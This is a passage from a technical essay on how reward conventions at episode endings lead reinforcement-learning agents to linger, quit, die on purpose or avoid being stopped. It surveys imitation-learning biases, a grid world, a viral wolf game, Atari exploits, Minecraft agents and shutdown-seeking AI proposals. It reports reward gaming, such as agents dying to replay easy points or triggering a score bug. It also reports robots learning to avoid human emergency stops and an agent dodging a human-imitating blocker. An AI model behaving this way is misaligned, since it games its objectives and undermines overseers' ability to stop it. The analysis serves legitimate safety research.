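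The zero-reward convention does not by itself favour ending. Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and must eventually settle in either the terminal state or one of n other states. If all n + 1 rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so ending is best with probability 1/(n + 1). If instead the terminal reward is fixed at 0 and the other n are drawn independently from a continuous distribution symmetric around 0, ending is best only when all n draws are negative, which has probability 2^−n. With ten other states, the probability that ending is best falls from 1 in 11 to about 1 in 1,000.

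That result depends heavily on the symmetry. If each draw is negative with probability q, ending is best with probability q^n. With ten states and q = 0.9, this is about 35%. If all the rewards are positive, ending is never best. A time penalty has a stronger effect because it lowers the reward in every state. If the penalty is larger than any reward, ending is always best, however many other states there are.

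Under the zero convention, what most reward functions favour depends on how often engineers choose rewards that are negative overall, which has nothing to do with the orbit count.

### When the program learns the reward

In the cases so far, a person chose the rewards. In imitation learning, an engineer instead supplies demonstrations by an expert, and the program learns to behave like the expert. One common method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains two programs against each other. One program, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given state and action came from the expert. The other, the learner, gets more reward when D is higher, so it learns to become harder to tell apart from the expert.

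Engineers turn D into a reward in several ways. The formulas below all increase with D, so they give the learner more reward the more it resembles the expert, but their values differ in sign.

| Reward formula | Possible values | Reward when D = 0.5 | Bias if ending is worth zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −log(1 − D) | never negative | 0.69 | towards carrying on |
| log D | never positive | −0.69 | towards ending |
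| log D − log(1 − D) | either sign | 0 | towards ending early in training |

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found that GAIL and several related methods implicitly give zero reward after the episode ends. The sign of the learned reward then affects behaviour regardless of what the expert did.

Their example of lingering has two ordinary states, A and B, and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes from A to B and then to the goal. The learner goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. The move from A to B makes up half of the moves on both routes, so a fully trained discriminator gives it D = 1/2. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the learner's, so it gets D = 2/3. The expert never goes back from B to A, so that move gets D = 0. Under −log(1 − D), the three rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and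 0. At γ = 0.99, the total reward is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour, which is higher because the learner receives the reward for moving from A to B twice.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call this survival bias. They show that it occurs even when the discriminator makes no mistakes. Suppose the reward is always R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. If γ is above about 0.62, an agent earns more by following the expert until the last step and then going in circles than by finishing the task. Engineers normally set γ much closer to 1.

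They call the opposite problem termination bias. Suppose an expert balances on one leg for 100 steps and the learner copies it so well that D = 0.5 throughout. With the reward log D and γ = 0.99, this perfect imitation earns −43.9. Another learner falls over after five steps, and the discriminator assigns each of those steps only a 1% probability of coming from the expert (D = 0.01). That learner imitates the expert worse but earns more, −22.6, because it collects fewer negative rewards before its episode ends.

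The third formula can give positive or negative rewards, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that it also causes problems at the start of training. An untrained learner is easy to tell apart from an expert, so D is low and most rewards are negative. Learners then commonly end the episode early to avoid further penalties instead of imitating the expert.

Experiments show how much these biases can contribute to the apparent success of imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, with an untrained discriminator that always output D = 0.5. Under −log(1 − D), the robot received 0.69 for every step. It had no demonstrations, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than a program trained to copy the expert's actions directly. With the same formula, a robot arm that had to touch a block as quickly as possible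 failed completely, despite having 600 demonstrations.

A larger comparison, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), found the same pattern in environments where episodes vary in length. The positive reward did much better than the others when the software did not account for what happens after an episode ends, but it lost this advantage when the software represented the end as an explicit state. The advantage had come largely from the bias towards continuing the episode, which happened to suit the tasks.

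The problem also arises without a discriminator. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) describes it in a method that compares the costs of different runs. In its example, every state costs 10 except the successful final state, which costs 0. A demonstration that passes through four states before succeeding costs 40. A slower run that takes six states to succeed costs 60, and a run that fails at its third state costs only 30. The method therefore ranks failure above slow success. If every run had to last for seven states, with shorter ones repeating their final state, the failed run would cost 70, the most of the three, because the states after its failure would also be counted.

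### Two tests with three states

Full-sized tasks make it hard to tell whether a program has learned from the expert or merely benefited from a helpful bias. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces a set of very small tasks to separate such effects. Two of them, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, test for the bias at the end of an episode.

EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− have the same three states. From the first state, every action leads to the second. From the second, the agent can return to the first or move to the third, which ends the episode. Otherwise the episode stops after ten steps. In EarlyTerm+ every reward is +1, so the expert moves between the first two states until the step limit. In EarlyTerm− every reward is −1, so the expert ends the episode as soon as it can.

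Freire and colleagues scored each program by its true reward, on a scale where random behaviour gets 0 and the expert gets 1. If each action earns one reward, random behaviour lasts 3.875 steps on average. In EarlyTerm+, ending at the first opportunity earns 2 out of a possible 10 and scores −0.31. In EarlyTerm−, never ending earns −10, compared with a best possible total of −2, and scores −3.27. They set any score below −1 to −1 to keep the tasks comparable.

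They trained each program on demonstrations from an optimal expert, with 15 random seeds and 500,000 steps per run. Three implementations of GAIL gave the following results.

| Source of the GAIL code | EarlyTerm+, where ending is a mistake | EarlyTerm−, where ending is correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The imitation library | expert level | worse than random |
| The Stable Baselines library | expert level | worse than random |
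| Justin Fu's inverse_rl code | worse than random | expert level |

All three are supposed to be the same algorithm. Each matches the expert on one task and does worse than random on the other, so neither result is good evidence of imitation. Freire and colleagues concluded that the learned reward has a negative bias in Fu's version and a positive bias in the other two.

In EarlyTerm+, Fu's version ends the episode when it could have continued, as its expert always did, for a true reward five times higher. Ending was optimal only for the learned reward, which is always negative, combined with a value of zero for the terminal state. Freire and colleagues inferred this bias from the program's behaviour, and the learned reward keeps changing during training, so the behaviour may not exactly match what is optimal for that reward. Still, bad luck in exploration is an unlikely explanation in an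 environment with only three states and one real choice. In EarlyTerm−, the same program also ends the episode, but there ending is optimal under both the true reward and the learned one.

Freire and colleagues also tested a method that learns a reward by comparing pairs of short segments of behaviour. In these tasks, all segments of the same length have the same true reward, so the comparisons contain no information and the agent keeps its random initial reward function. Some runs matched the expert and others did no better than chance. If such an agent ends its episode, it may be following its learned reward faithfully, but that reward is unrelated to the task.

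### Repairs and their limits

The most direct fix is to stop assuming that the end is worth zero. Kostrikov and colleagues add a state after the end of each episode, in both the expert's demonstrations and the learner's runs, and let the discriminator learn a reward for it. If the expert never ends its episodes, only the learner reaches this state, so D is low there and ending becomes unattractive. If the expert does end them, the state looks like expert behaviour and earns a suitable reward. They also tried calculating the state's value directly, as its reward divided by 1 − γ, but found this much less stable. *LS-IQ* (2023) nevertheless uses the direct calculation successfully in a related method, which fixes the reward after the end at a high value for the expert's endings and a low value for the learner's.

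This repair works less well when an episode can end in several ways. Jena and colleagues tested it on five small grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends it, but only the red door counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent has to open a red door and then a blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red one is open. In DistShift, the agent can end the episode by touching lava. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded.

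| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| log D, with D fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned reward after the end | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With D fixed at 0.5, the agent loses 0.69 in reward at every step and gets no information about the expert. In GoToDoor, Jena and colleagues saw it run to the nearest door, whatever its colour. Learning a reward for the state after the end did no better on this task. Its 26% success rate is about what an agent would get by picking one of four doors at random. They attribute this to every door leading to the same artificial state, so an agent rewarded mainly for reaching that state gains little by choosing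 the right door. However, they used their own version of the method with a different learning algorithm, so the original might have done better.

Jena and colleagues recommend the formula in the bottom row, which they call neutral because it can take either sign. Its advantage over log D is less certain than it looks in the table. Each figure comes from 60 runs, so 0.97 and 0.93 in GoToDoor differ by about two runs. All five tasks also end when the agent succeeds, and none rewards staying alive. Kostrikov and colleagues had found that the same formula encourages early endings at the start of training in environments that do reward survival.

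Another approach is to choose the reward's sign to fit the task. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes how positive learned rewards can keep a robot from ever finishing a manipulation task, because finishing would stop the rewards. The remedy is to cap the learned reward and subtract the cap, so that the reward is always negative and the robot has a reason to finish. This suits tasks where only success ends the episode. If dropping the object also ended it, the robot would have a reason to drop the object.

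Kobayashi's repair deliberately sets the value after the end too low, whatever the sign of the rewards. On the double pendulum with shifted rewards, it raised the average scores from about 36 to roughly 6,000 and 8,100, and it was the only method tested that taught the real robot to swing properly. However, it can make an agent keep exploring after finding a successful ending, and Kobayashi acknowledges that the formula for how far to lower the value is partly a rule of thumb. The documentation for the imitation library, one of those in the DERAIL comparison, gives a general warning against environments with variable-length episodes, because engineers have to design the ending conditions by hand for each environment.

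The zero convention can also produce what looks like resistance to being stopped. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes robots that learn while a human expert watches and presses an emergency stop when something goes wrong. If the software records each stop as a terminal state, the robot learns to avoid interventions even when the reward meant to discourage them is always zero. It puts avoiding them ahead of the task, and its success rate collapses. The remedy is to record the stop as an interruption. The episode still ends, but the learning algorithm uses the estimated value of the next state instead of zero, as if the run had continued.

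## When every step costs: a grid world and a wolf that hit a rock

Designers can give each ending its own reward instead of leaving its value to a software convention. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig do this in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter in the third edition of their artificial intelligence textbook, using a small grid with one good exit and one bad exit. The example shows exactly how large the penalty for each step must be before an optimal agent deliberately takes the bad exit.

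### The grid

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top row | | | | exit, +1 |
| Middle row | | wall | | exit, −1 |
| Bottom row | start | | | |

The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side, at right angles, with probability 0.1 each. If it runs into the wall or the edge of the grid, it stays where it is. With perfect control, it could reach the good exit by moving up twice and then right three times. With slips, that fixed sequence works only about a third of the time, so the agent needs a policy that gives a move for every square.

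Either exit ends the run. The agent gets a reward r for each step it spends on any other square, with no discounting. In the standard version r is −0.04, so an agent that reaches the good exit after ten steps gets a total of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Russell and Norvig then vary only r.

| Reward per step, r | What the optimal agent does |
| --- | --- |
| above 0 | avoids both exits forever |
| between −0.0221 and 0 | heads for the good exit and never risks slipping into the bad one |
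| between −0.4278 and −0.0850 | takes the shortest route to the good exit and accepts the risk |
| below −1.6284 | heads for the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one |

Six other policies are optimal for values of r in the gaps. When r is −0.04, for example, the agent heads for the good exit, but from the bottom of the third column it takes the longer route to avoid the bad one.

When the penalty for each step is very small, the agent's caution can look odd. On the square to the left of the bad exit, the agent pushes left into the wall. Four times in five it stays where it is, and otherwise it slips up or down, but it can never slip right into the exit. In the corner below the bad exit, it pushes down against the edge until it slips left to safety, which takes ten tries on average.

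### Where the bad exit becomes the best one

Behaviour changes at sharp boundaries for a reason that an exercise in *Making Complex Decisions* hints at: the value of any fixed policy is a linear function of r. In this grid,

value = P(good exit) − P(bad exit) + r × (expected number of steps).

The expected return of each policy that eventually reaches an exit is therefore a straight line when plotted against r. The policy with the highest line is optimal, so the optimal policy changes where the top two lines cross. For the square to the left of the bad exit, two lines matter when r is very negative.

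| First move from the square left of the bad exit | Chance of ending at the good exit | Expected steps | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| up, towards the good exit | 88% | 2.33 | 0.75 + 2.33r |
| right, into the bad exit | 9% | 1.38 | −0.82 + 1.38r |

Going right saves almost one step on average but lowers the expected exit reward by about 1.57. The two moves are equally good at r ≈ −1.65. At r = −2, going up is worth −3.90 and going right is worth −3.57, so the agent should take the bad exit even though the good one is only two moves away.

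This boundary is slightly lower than the textbook's −1.6284, which explains a small disagreement between the textbook and Gao (2021), *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, a set of university lecture notes that shows the optimal move in every square. In Gao's diagram for r below −1.6284, the agent on this square still goes for the good exit because that is better on average. The calculation supports Gao for r between −1.6284 and −1.65, and the textbook for r below −1.65.

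The step cost that justifies taking the bad exit depends on where the agent is. In the corner directly below that exit, stepping in is optimal once a step costs more than about 0.45, because the only other way out is through a square that is then worth less than −1. At that cost, an agent at the start should still head for the good exit. If moves never failed, the good exit would be worth 1 + 5r from the start and the bad one −1 + 4r, so the agent should switch when a step costs more than 2. Slips lower this threshold to about 1.56, partly because the quickest route to the good exit passes the bad one, and the agent sometimes slips into it.

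If r is positive, an agent that stays in the grid collects an infinite total, so all policies that avoid both exits are equally good. But the boundary is at exactly zero only when there is no discounting. At γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 10r, so an agent beside the good exit should still take its +1 if r is below 0.1. Gao points out that a γ of 0.9 could represent a 10% chance of never reaching the next step. An agent may then leave a pleasant environment for a sure reward because the environment might not last.

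The agent that takes the bad exit at r = −2 is optimal, and it ends its run on purpose. This is consistent with the power-seeking theorems, which allow such exceptions in every orbit. The theorems imply less about this grid than about the eight-state environment. The corollary on terminal states compares places where the agent can stay forever, and slips prevent it from staying on any ordinary square. Even if it pushes into a corner, it slides out one time in ten. If each exit counts as a terminal state with its own reward, the corollary implies that most reward functions favour avoiding the bad exit and that most favour avoiding the good one, but not that most favour avoiding both.

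### The bad exit for an agent that can't find the good one

An agent can also take the bad exit when the penalty per step is small, if it has not yet learned to do anything better. *MDP*, Hahsler's coded version of the textbook example, gives figures that illustrate this. Hahsler applies the −0.04 reward to each move that doesn't reach an exit, which raises the value of every square by 0.04 and leaves the best policy unchanged.

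Hahsler simulated each of three policies 1,000 times from the start square. The optimal policy earned 0.74 on average. A hand-written rule (go up, then right along the top row) earned 0.70. A policy with a randomly chosen move for each square earned −4 in every run, because it never reached either exit within Hahsler's limit of 100 moves.

Heading straight for the bad exit would earn about −1.1. A learning program that had tried only this and the random policy would rank the bad exit far higher. Yet at this step cost the optimal agent doesn't aim for the bad exit from any square. Someone watching the learner would see the same behaviour as in the optimal agent at r = −2, but that agent has no better option, whereas the learner has not found the policy worth 0.74.

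### The wolf and the rock

In 2021, an agent that ended its own episodes went viral on the Chinese internet. It was a wolf in a simple hunting game, designed to catch as many sheep as possible. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, Jeff Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, gives the rewards as +10 for catching a sheep, −1 for running into a rock and −0.1 for each second of delay. After 20,000 training iterations, the designers found that the wolf was getting worse at hunting. It had learned to run into a rock, which ended its life.

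Many people saw their own burnout in the wolf. One commenter compared the wolves to temporary workers who lose a little of their youth every second, and the sheep to promotions and bonuses they will never get. On this reading, hitting the rock was *tangping*, or "lying flat", a popular term for opting out of overwork.

The rewards show when lying flat would have been the right choice. Suppose that a chase lasts T seconds whether or not it succeeds, that it ends in a catch with probability p, and that the game then stops. Without discounting, the chase is worth

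10p − 0.1T.

If the wolf instead reaches a rock after t seconds, it gets

−1 − 0.1t.

The chase is better if 10p is greater than 0.1(T − t) − 1, or

p > (T − t − 10)/100.

| Extra seconds the chase takes, T − t | Chance of a catch above which chasing is better |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.10 |
| 35 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 0.50 |
| 110 | 1 (even a certain catch only ties) |

If the wolf has no chance of a catch, it should hit the rock when the chase would last more than 10 more seconds. If the chase would last 20 more seconds, hitting the rock is better only if the probability of a catch, p, is below 0.1. The reward for a catch offsets the penalty for 100 seconds of delay, so a wolf with even modest skill should usually hunt.

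The conclusion is similar if a chase has no fixed length. Suppose the wolf has a constant chance h of catching a sheep each second and hunts until it catches one. It needs 1/h seconds on average, so the hunt is worth 10 − 0.1/h. Hitting a rock at once is worth −1, so hunting is better if the average catch takes less than 110 seconds.

The commenter who compared the sheep to promotions that never come was describing a wolf with p = 0. A beginner's p may be close to 0, but p depends on the wolf's skill as well as on the game. Suppose a rock is 2 seconds away and a chase takes 22. A wolf that succeeds 5% of the time gets −1.7 on average from chasing and −1.2 from hitting the rock. If practice raised its success rate to 60%, it would average 3.8 from chasing.

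Getting from 5% to 60% is difficult because early improvement doesn't make hunting better than hitting the rock. At 8%, the chase is still worth only −1.4. A wolf that hits the rock after 2 seconds also gets very little practice at hunting. This may be why the designers saw the wolf get worse at catching sheep as training went on. The program could still have been getting better at collecting reward.

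### Undertrained or badly rewarded?

ChinAI presents the wolf as a misspecified system, meaning that its rewards did not express what the designers wanted. Sdust, one of the designers, said in a video on the Chinese site Bilibili that the main problem was instead too few training iterations. When the designers trained the program for longer, the wolf eventually learned to catch sheep.

Sdust's explanation fits the arithmetic better. The rewards made a quick catch far more valuable than the rock, so a wolf that maximised them would have hunted wherever it had a reasonable chance. But the critics of the reward were partly right. The small penalty for hitting a rock made crashing attractive to a wolf that could not yet hunt, and a larger penalty could have prevented this. If a game lasted at most 60 seconds, a penalty of more than 6 would make crashing worse than even a hopeless chase. That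 would stop the wolf from crashing on purpose, although it might then wander until time ran out.

The later training is the best evidence that hitting the rock was not optimal. If it had been, more training under the same rewards should have made the wolf hit the rock more reliably. Instead, the wolf learned to hunt. This inference holds only if the designers did not also change the rewards or the game. ChinAI mentions only the extra iterations.

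ChinAI's account is secondhand, drawn from Sdust's video and an article in the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan. The designers do not seem to have published a paper, code or training curves. ChinAI doesn't say what counted as an iteration, how long a game lasted, how often the trained wolf caught a sheep or how much extra training it needed. The rewards and the order of events are clear enough to support the argument above, but nobody could use this account to measure how common such failures are.

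If the account is right, hitting the rock was the best option the program had found, but not the best one available. The original power-seeking theorems are about optimal policies, so they do not cover this wolf. Its behavior is also only weak evidence against Bostrom's informal thesis. The wolf did not try to survive, even though surviving would have helped it get more reward, but the thesis is about capable agents and this wolf could not yet catch sheep.

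Other agents that end their own episodes need the same check. Ending the episode was probably optimal for Kobayashi's simulated pendulums, but the Pac-Man agent and the agent that left the room in Irpan's story might, like the wolf, have found something better with more training.

Even a fully trained wolf might sometimes be right to hit the rock. If the nearest sheep were so far away that catching it would take over 110 seconds longer than reaching a rock, even a certain catch would not make up for the delay. The wolf would then be like the agent in the corner below the bad exit, which should quit at a step cost too low to justify quitting from the start.

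## When death is not the end: the Road Runner agent

The wolf's game ended when it hit the rock. Many video games instead give the player several lives, so the game can continue after the character dies. An agent that dies on purpose in such a game may be using death to reach another state in the game.

### Dying to repeat a level

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes such an agent in Road Runner, an Atari game in which the Coyote chases a bird along a road. The player scores by eating birdseed and knocking out the Coyote. *Principled Exploration via Optimistic Bootstrapping and Backward Induction* (2021) lists 100 points for seed and 1,000 for getting a car to run over the Coyote. The bird can easily escape on Level 1, but trained agents learn to let the Coyote catch it. If the bird dies at the right moment, the agent repeats part of Level 1, where it earns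 more points than it would on Level 2.

Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum, meaning a policy that scores higher than all similar policies but lower than some very different one. If the agent changes its play slightly and survives, it reaches Level 2, which it plays badly, so its score falls. Level 2 takes a long time to master, and an agent that keeps dying on Level 1 gets little practice at it. Saunders and colleagues think a human player would never get stuck like this.

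A stuck agent can still score well. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) reports that Road Runner agents typically outscore people by using an exploit very unlike human play, presumably this one. The best human demonstration in that work scored 20,200 points. It is reasonable to guess that an agent that had mastered Level 2 would score even more, but Saunders and colleagues did not test this.

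Agents also get stuck in loops that don't involve dying. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes one in Bank Heist, where bonuses reappear whenever the player changes level. The agent collected the same bonus over and over until time ran out. In both loops, easy points keep coming back.

Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent the deaths with a program that imitated a human overseer and blocked fatal moves. The agent found another way to die that the program did not recognise. A corrected version cut the death rate to about a fiftieth of its level without oversight.

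Some of the deaths in these experiments earned the agent nothing. Before the agent found its new way to die, its death rate rose briefly several times. Its reward fell each time, so these deaths were probably plain failures. In another experiment, Saunders and colleagues made the penalty for dying larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, but it still sometimes got stuck in a policy of dying quickly. Telling an exploit from a failure requires looking at the reward as well as the deaths.

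### Where a lost life leads

This simplified diagram of Road Runner leaves out lives lost on Level 2, except the last.

```
Level 1, early part ───► Level 1, later part ───► Level 2
        ▲                         │
        └─── lose a spare life ───┘

Either level ─── lose the last life ───► Game over (no way out)
```

Only "Game over" is a terminal state, meaning that no action can leave it. Losing a spare life returns the agent to a part of the game it has already played. The agent has one life fewer, so the state is technically different, but it can still move and score.

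If death leads to a restart, its value is

γ × V(restart) − any penalty for dying,

where V(restart) is what the agent can expect to earn from the restart onwards. This can be higher than the value of carrying on, even if every reward in the game is positive. That is why the Road Runner agent can profit from dying, although the ideal agent of Martin and colleagues, for which death is worth zero, would never choose certain death with positive rewards.

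Dying can sometimes increase the agent's score. Suppose, for example, that repeating part of Level 1 earns 600 points and takes one minute, including the time lost to dying.

| Skill on Level 2 | Points per minute | Minutes per life | Points per life | Best choice if time is short | Best choice if lives are short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beginner | 200 | 2 | 400 | die and repeat | die and repeat |
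| Improving | 450 | 2 | 900 | die and repeat | carry on |
| Skilled | 900 | 3 | 2,700 | carry on | carry on |

The agent should compare points per minute if time is scarce, but if lives are scarce, it should compare the 600 points it gets for losing a life on Level 1 with what that life would earn on Level 2. The two comparisons give different answers in the middle row. Time mattered a lot to the agent in *Trial without Error*, because its discount rate of 0.99 put about 63% of the total weight on the next 100 steps.

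The beginner gives up 400 points for every minute it practises on Level 2, so, like the wolf, it has little incentive to practise what it does badly.

On its last life, the agent has no reason to die at any level of skill, because it would get no restart. An agent that had learned the exploit properly should therefore stop letting the Coyote catch it once it has no lives to spare. An agent that still let itself be caught would probably have learned a habit that doesn't depend on the number of lives left.

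### Trading a life for a life

In the arcade game Q*bert, an agent found a way to die without running out of lives. Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter trained it with an evolution strategy in *Back to Basics* (2018). In each round, the program makes 798 randomly altered copies of the current policy, plays a game with each, and moves the policy towards the 50 that scored best.

In Q*bert, the player hops between platforms while enemies chase it. The agent collects some points at the start and then stops trying to complete the level. It waits until an enemy is next to it, then jumps off the edge. The enemy follows and dies too. The agent loses a life, but killing the enemy earns enough points for a new one, so it can repeat the cycle.

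Chrabaszcz and colleagues deliberately let each training episode run through several lives so that agents could learn strategies that span more than one. Their method compares only the total scores of whole games, so it never assigns a value to dying. A policy that jumps off the edge is selected if its final score is high.

The cycle was probably not the best policy available. Another of their Q*bert agents finished the first level and then triggered a bug that earned it close to a million points within the 25,000-step limit, though it did so in only 8 of 30 test games. As in Road Runner, the agent that kept dying had found a reliable source of points and stayed with it.

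Language models playing games also use death as a shortcut. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents given the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, which lives in a separate region called the End. A player who dies there returns to its bed in the main world. When the dragon got stuck, all four agents jumped into the void within six minutes of each other so that the empty region would unload and the dragon would reset.

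These deaths had a clearer purpose than those in Road Runner, because the agents had written themselves a rule to leave the End whenever the dragon got stuck. They died 605 times and won after 27 hours. Dying could put their progress at risk. One agent drowned while carrying all twelve items needed to open the portal to the End, and a teammate recovered them two and a half minutes before they would have vanished.

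A language model can also misjudge this kind of shortcut. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a model playing Pokémon that, instead of trying to walk out, let its whole team faint to be carried to the nearest Pokémon Center, which cost it half its money. Google's team blamed false information that had built up in the model's context, the text it works from.

### Curiosity and the familiar start

The same trip back to the start can also make an agent avoid death. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without giving them the score. A neural network predicted what would happen after each action, and the agent's reward was the size of the prediction error, so the reward was higher in parts of the game that the network still predicted poorly.

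Burda and colleagues also removed the signal that marks the end of an episode, having noticed that it can reveal what the designers want. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, an agent can score highly if it gets +1 for every step it stays alive and nothing after death. The curious agents' rewards were prediction errors, which are never negative, so the agents would have had a similar reason to survive if their rewards had stopped at death, as is usual. Without the signal, the learning algorithm treats death as one more step, followed by whatever reward the agent can get after the restart.

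The agents avoided dying anyway. Burda and colleagues explain that death returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen so often that they could predict it well. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the agent breaks more of them. When the agent runs out of lives, the game restores the full wall, which the agent can easily predict.

Curious agents using one version of the method outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. But scores are an indirect measure of survival, since the Road Runner agent raised its score by dying. Burda and colleagues also let curious agents control both paddles in the table-tennis game Pong, and the rallies grew so long that the game software broke down. This fits their explanation, but long rallies might also have been surprising in themselves. A more direct test would be to change the start of the game after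 every death. If the agents avoid dying because the start is familiar, they should become less careful.

Nobody rewarded these agents for surviving, so they are a small example of survival as a means to something else. They stay alive to find novelty, which a restart does not bring back. The Road Runner agent faces the same kind of restart but dies on purpose, because the birdseed reappears and it can collect it again.

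*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), by the same lead researchers, combined curiosity with the game's score. It describes a player called Alice who attempts a risky jump to reach a secret room. If she fails, she loses only the time it takes to replay familiar parts. An agent that counts everything after "game over" as zero would be too cautious about the jump. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to discover, agents driven only by curiosity explored more when their future reward carried over into the next game.

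The combined agent's score does not carry over after a game over. If it did, the agent could collect a reward near the start, deliberately end the game and repeat this forever. A game over is therefore a terminal state for points but only a reset for curiosity.

### Resets between training episodes

The agents in Road Runner, Q*bert and Minecraft keep playing after they die, so their deaths don't show that they prefer to stop. These deaths also don't contradict the power-seeking theorems' result about shutdown, because losing a spare life does not lead to a terminal state. If an agent could always restart and get back to everything it could reach before, a single death would not change its best long-run average reward under any reward function.

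Training raises a similar question, because the software normally starts a new episode when one ends. After the wolf hit the rock, another hunt began. But under the usual convention of zero reward after an episode ends, the next hunt gave the wolf no reason to hit the rock. If later hunts had counted, hitting the rock might have been a quick way to start a new hunt with the sheep closer.

*CrafterDojo* (2025) gives an example in which death really ends the episode. In Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, an agent trained without a penalty for dying ended its run early once it could unlock nothing more and had little left to lose. When trained with a penalty, it lived longer and scored higher, so some of the earlier deaths had probably kept it from unlocking achievements.

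During training, some Atari researchers tell the learning algorithm that losing a life ends the episode, although the game continues. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) defends this by saying that it is hard to imagine the best policy losing a life on purpose. Road Runner and Q*bert show how losing a life on purpose could be the best policy, at least for an agent that has not mastered the rest of the game. This setting should remove the incentive for the Road Runner exploit, because the points from the repeated section would no longer count as a benefit of dying.

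However, *Dopamine* (2018) points out that the setting prevents the agent from learning what happens after it loses a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, one learning method averaged 1,127 points without the setting and 143 with it, according to *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016). *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) recommends ending episodes only when the game is over.

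The best evidence that this choice affects behaviour comes from Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*. They trained agents on the same tasks in two ways, either ignoring or counting rewards after a reset, then ran all the agents for 10,000 steps with resets allowed. In the Humanoid task, a simulated robot has to run as fast as possible, and the software resets it when it is about to fall. In the Atari games, a reset happens when the agent has lost all its lives. SAC, PPO and DQN are standard learning algorithms.

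| Task and algorithm | Resets, later rewards ignored | Resets, later rewards counted | Reward per step, ignored | Reward per step, counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid, SAC | 1.4 | 163.5 | 6.16 | 8.01 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 66.0 | 171.5 | 5.30 | 7.65 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | 32.2 | 54.1 | 0.126 | 0.143 |
| Seaquest, SAC | 4.6 | 39.2 | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| Breakout, SAC | 202.8 | 64.2 | 0.026 | 0.033 |

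In most cases, the agents that counted later rewards reset more often and earned more reward, although the opposite happened in Breakout with SAC. Each reset took 10 points from the robot's reward. For the first Humanoid agent in the table, that comes to only 0.16 per step, much less than the 1.85 it gained. Wan and colleagues think the agents took more aggressive actions, which earned more reward but made falls more likely. The robot had less reason to be careful, but it was probably not trying to fall.

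Many of the falls may also have been unnecessary. When Wan and colleagues raised the penalty for a reset from 1 to 100, the SAC agent on Humanoid went from 215 resets to about 2. Its reward per step, before subtracting the penalties, barely changed, from 7.64 to 7.61.

In another experiment, the agents had a reset action of their own instead of automatic resets. On Humanoid, an agent trained with another algorithm, DDPG, used it on almost a third of all steps. The agent earned 4.1 per step, less than the roughly 4.6 that random actions earned with automatic resets. Its frequent restarting was a failure to learn the task, though it looks deliberate.

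## Agents designed to want shutdown, or not to mind it

In most of the cases so far, the agent ended its run early when its designers did not want it to. Some researchers have proposed building AI systems that want to stop, as protection against systems that become too capable to control.

In 2016, Martin and colleagues suggested building agents that want to stop, based on their result that an ideal agent with negative rewards seeks death. They wanted a better tripwire, a mechanism that stops an AI if it does something forbidden. Engineers must specify in advance what an ordinary tripwire forbids, and a sufficiently intelligent agent may find a way around the rule. An agent that wants to stop needs no such rule. Once it is competent enough, it destroys itself instead of using its new abilities to become more intelligent.

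Martin and colleagues warned that an agent determined to destroy itself is also dangerous, and that designing a reasonably safe way for it to do so is hard.

### An off-button in a safe

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) develop the idea more fully. They propose giving an AI the single final goal of shutting down and placing it in an "unfriendly environment" that keeps the goal out of reach until the AI develops a dangerous capability. For example, engineers worried about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe that the AI can open on its own only by cracking the codes. An AI that cannot hack has to earn access to the safe by doing tasks for people. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down.

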